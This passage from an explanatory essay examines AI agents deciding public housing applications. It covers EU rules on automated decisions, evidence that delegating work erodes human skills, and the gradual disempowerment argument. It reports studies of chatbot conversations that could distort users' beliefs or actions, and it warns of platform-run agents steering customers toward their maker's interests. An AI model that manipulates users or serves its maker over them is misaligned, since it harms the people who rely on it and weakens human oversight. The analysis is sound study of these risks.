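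The member states were more cautious than the Commission. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change from an early compromise. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, seems to restore the wording of a right, but its recital still lets a company automate a decision needed for a contract even when a human could have made it.

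The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament expects to do so in February. For now, Article 22 applies unchanged. If adopted, the looser contract exception would matter more to people dealing with banks and private landlords than to applicants for public housing assistance.

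### Users who can no longer take the task back

The city can switch its agent off, but it may no longer be able to do the work without it. If it kept 13 caseworkers and each file took 15 minutes, they could decide 416 applications a day and the other 1,584 would wait. If lack of practice raised the time per file to 25 minutes, they could decide only about 250 a day.

The best-known evidence that people lose skills this way comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

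The result is troubling because the 19 doctors were experienced. After AI was introduced, the examination date determined whether a doctor used it, so doctors are less likely to have reserved it for particular patients. But no comparable group of doctors went without AI over the same months. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the decline, and the study cannot show whether the decline lasted.

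Randomised experiments give better evidence about causes, though usually over shorter periods. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Because the programmers were assigned at random, the assistant probably caused the difference. But the experiment measured one session of learning, so it is stronger evidence about new caseworkers than about experienced ones.

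A chatbot's design can change how it affects learning. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints written with teachers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48 percent, but once the researchers took it away, those students did 17 percent worse in an exam than students who had practised without a chatbot. The version with hints largely avoided that loss.

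Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) deals with judgement rather than skill. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as when Claude drafted a message to a partner and the user sent it unchanged. They judged that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort values and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Users rated conversations with such potential more favourably than others.

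These figures measure how often the pattern appears in transcripts, but they cannot show that Claude made anyone less independent, because the researchers did not follow the users' lives or compare them with similar people who had no chatbot. Someone already inclined to defer may simply write more deferential messages. The ratings do cast doubt on user satisfaction as a measure of agency.

There is less evidence about agents, and the closest comes from Anthropic's October 2026 trial with policy analysts. The option the agent favoured was chosen at random, so the trial establishes that the agent influenced the analysts' choices. But it covered only single assignments, so it cannot show whether people become more dependent over months.

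The housing office could protect its ability to take the work back by having caseworkers decide the 40 files in its daily random sample before they see the agent's answer. The city would also learn how often its staff and its agent disagree.

### How reasonable delegations can add up

Caseworkers also limit what a government can do. Suppose a council wants to save money by demanding documents that few poor families can produce. Some caseworkers would object, quietly make exceptions or call a journalist. An obedient agent would immediately apply the rule to every file.

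In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this concern to whole societies. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers; companies need workers and customers; and culture needs people to create and share it. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's wishes, and people lose the leverage they get from being able to strike, resign or refuse.

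This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each delegation can be sensible on its own, and an organisation that declines to delegate may lose out to competitors that delegate. The effects can also spread, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that no longer depend on taxpayers have less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of influence could be permanent. In 2021, UNESCO's member states raised a milder concern, that AI could in the long term challenge people's sense of agency.

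Critics can reply that people have sources of influence other than being useful. Pensioners no longer work, yet they vote, own property and often benefit from political decisions. If agents follow their users' wishes, people could also ask them to warn of a coming loss of control and help organise against it. On this view, gradual disempowerment would require either agents that do not serve their users or a public that knowingly gives its influence away.

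Kulveit and colleagues answer that votes and property rights depend on institutions that people currently staff and can disrupt. Oil states offer a partial precedent, since governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes have often given citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its case supports the critics where institutions are strong, and suggests that people should secure their say before they delegate heavily to AI. The mechanism is plausible, but the argument does not measure how likely people are to lose their say, or how quickly they would.

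For a city, the danger is easier to manage. Residents keep a say if the council votes on which decisions the agent may make, publishes the mandate, and lets the permission expire unless it votes to renew it. But voting to take those decisions back will have little effect if the city no longer has caseworkers who can make them.

### Agents that work for the applicant

Delegation can also give people more control over their lives. A blind tenant whose agent completes an inaccessible form no longer has to ask a neighbour to read her bank statements. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity, so it treats agency as compatible with relying on help. The tenant's agency depends on making the decisions herself and being able to check or change what the agent does.

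Agents could also help people deal with large organisations. A company can make a refund so tedious to claim that most customers give up, but an agent can keep filling in forms and waiting on hold. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argued in 2025 for "agent advocates" that users control, because agents run by large platforms could steer customers towards what suits the platform. A user would have little independence if their agent cancelled any subscription except those sold by its maker.

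In the housing office, such advocates could correct many mistakes. Suppose both of the day's wrong decisions are refusals. If half of those applicants appeal instead of one in ten, the office learns of an error every day on average instead of every five days. But if half of all 400 adverse decisions led to 50-minute appeals, the city would need about 21 caseworkers to hear them. It would be tempted to have another agent answer the appeals. The two agents could then settle an applicant's case between them, and she would still need Article 22 to reach a human.
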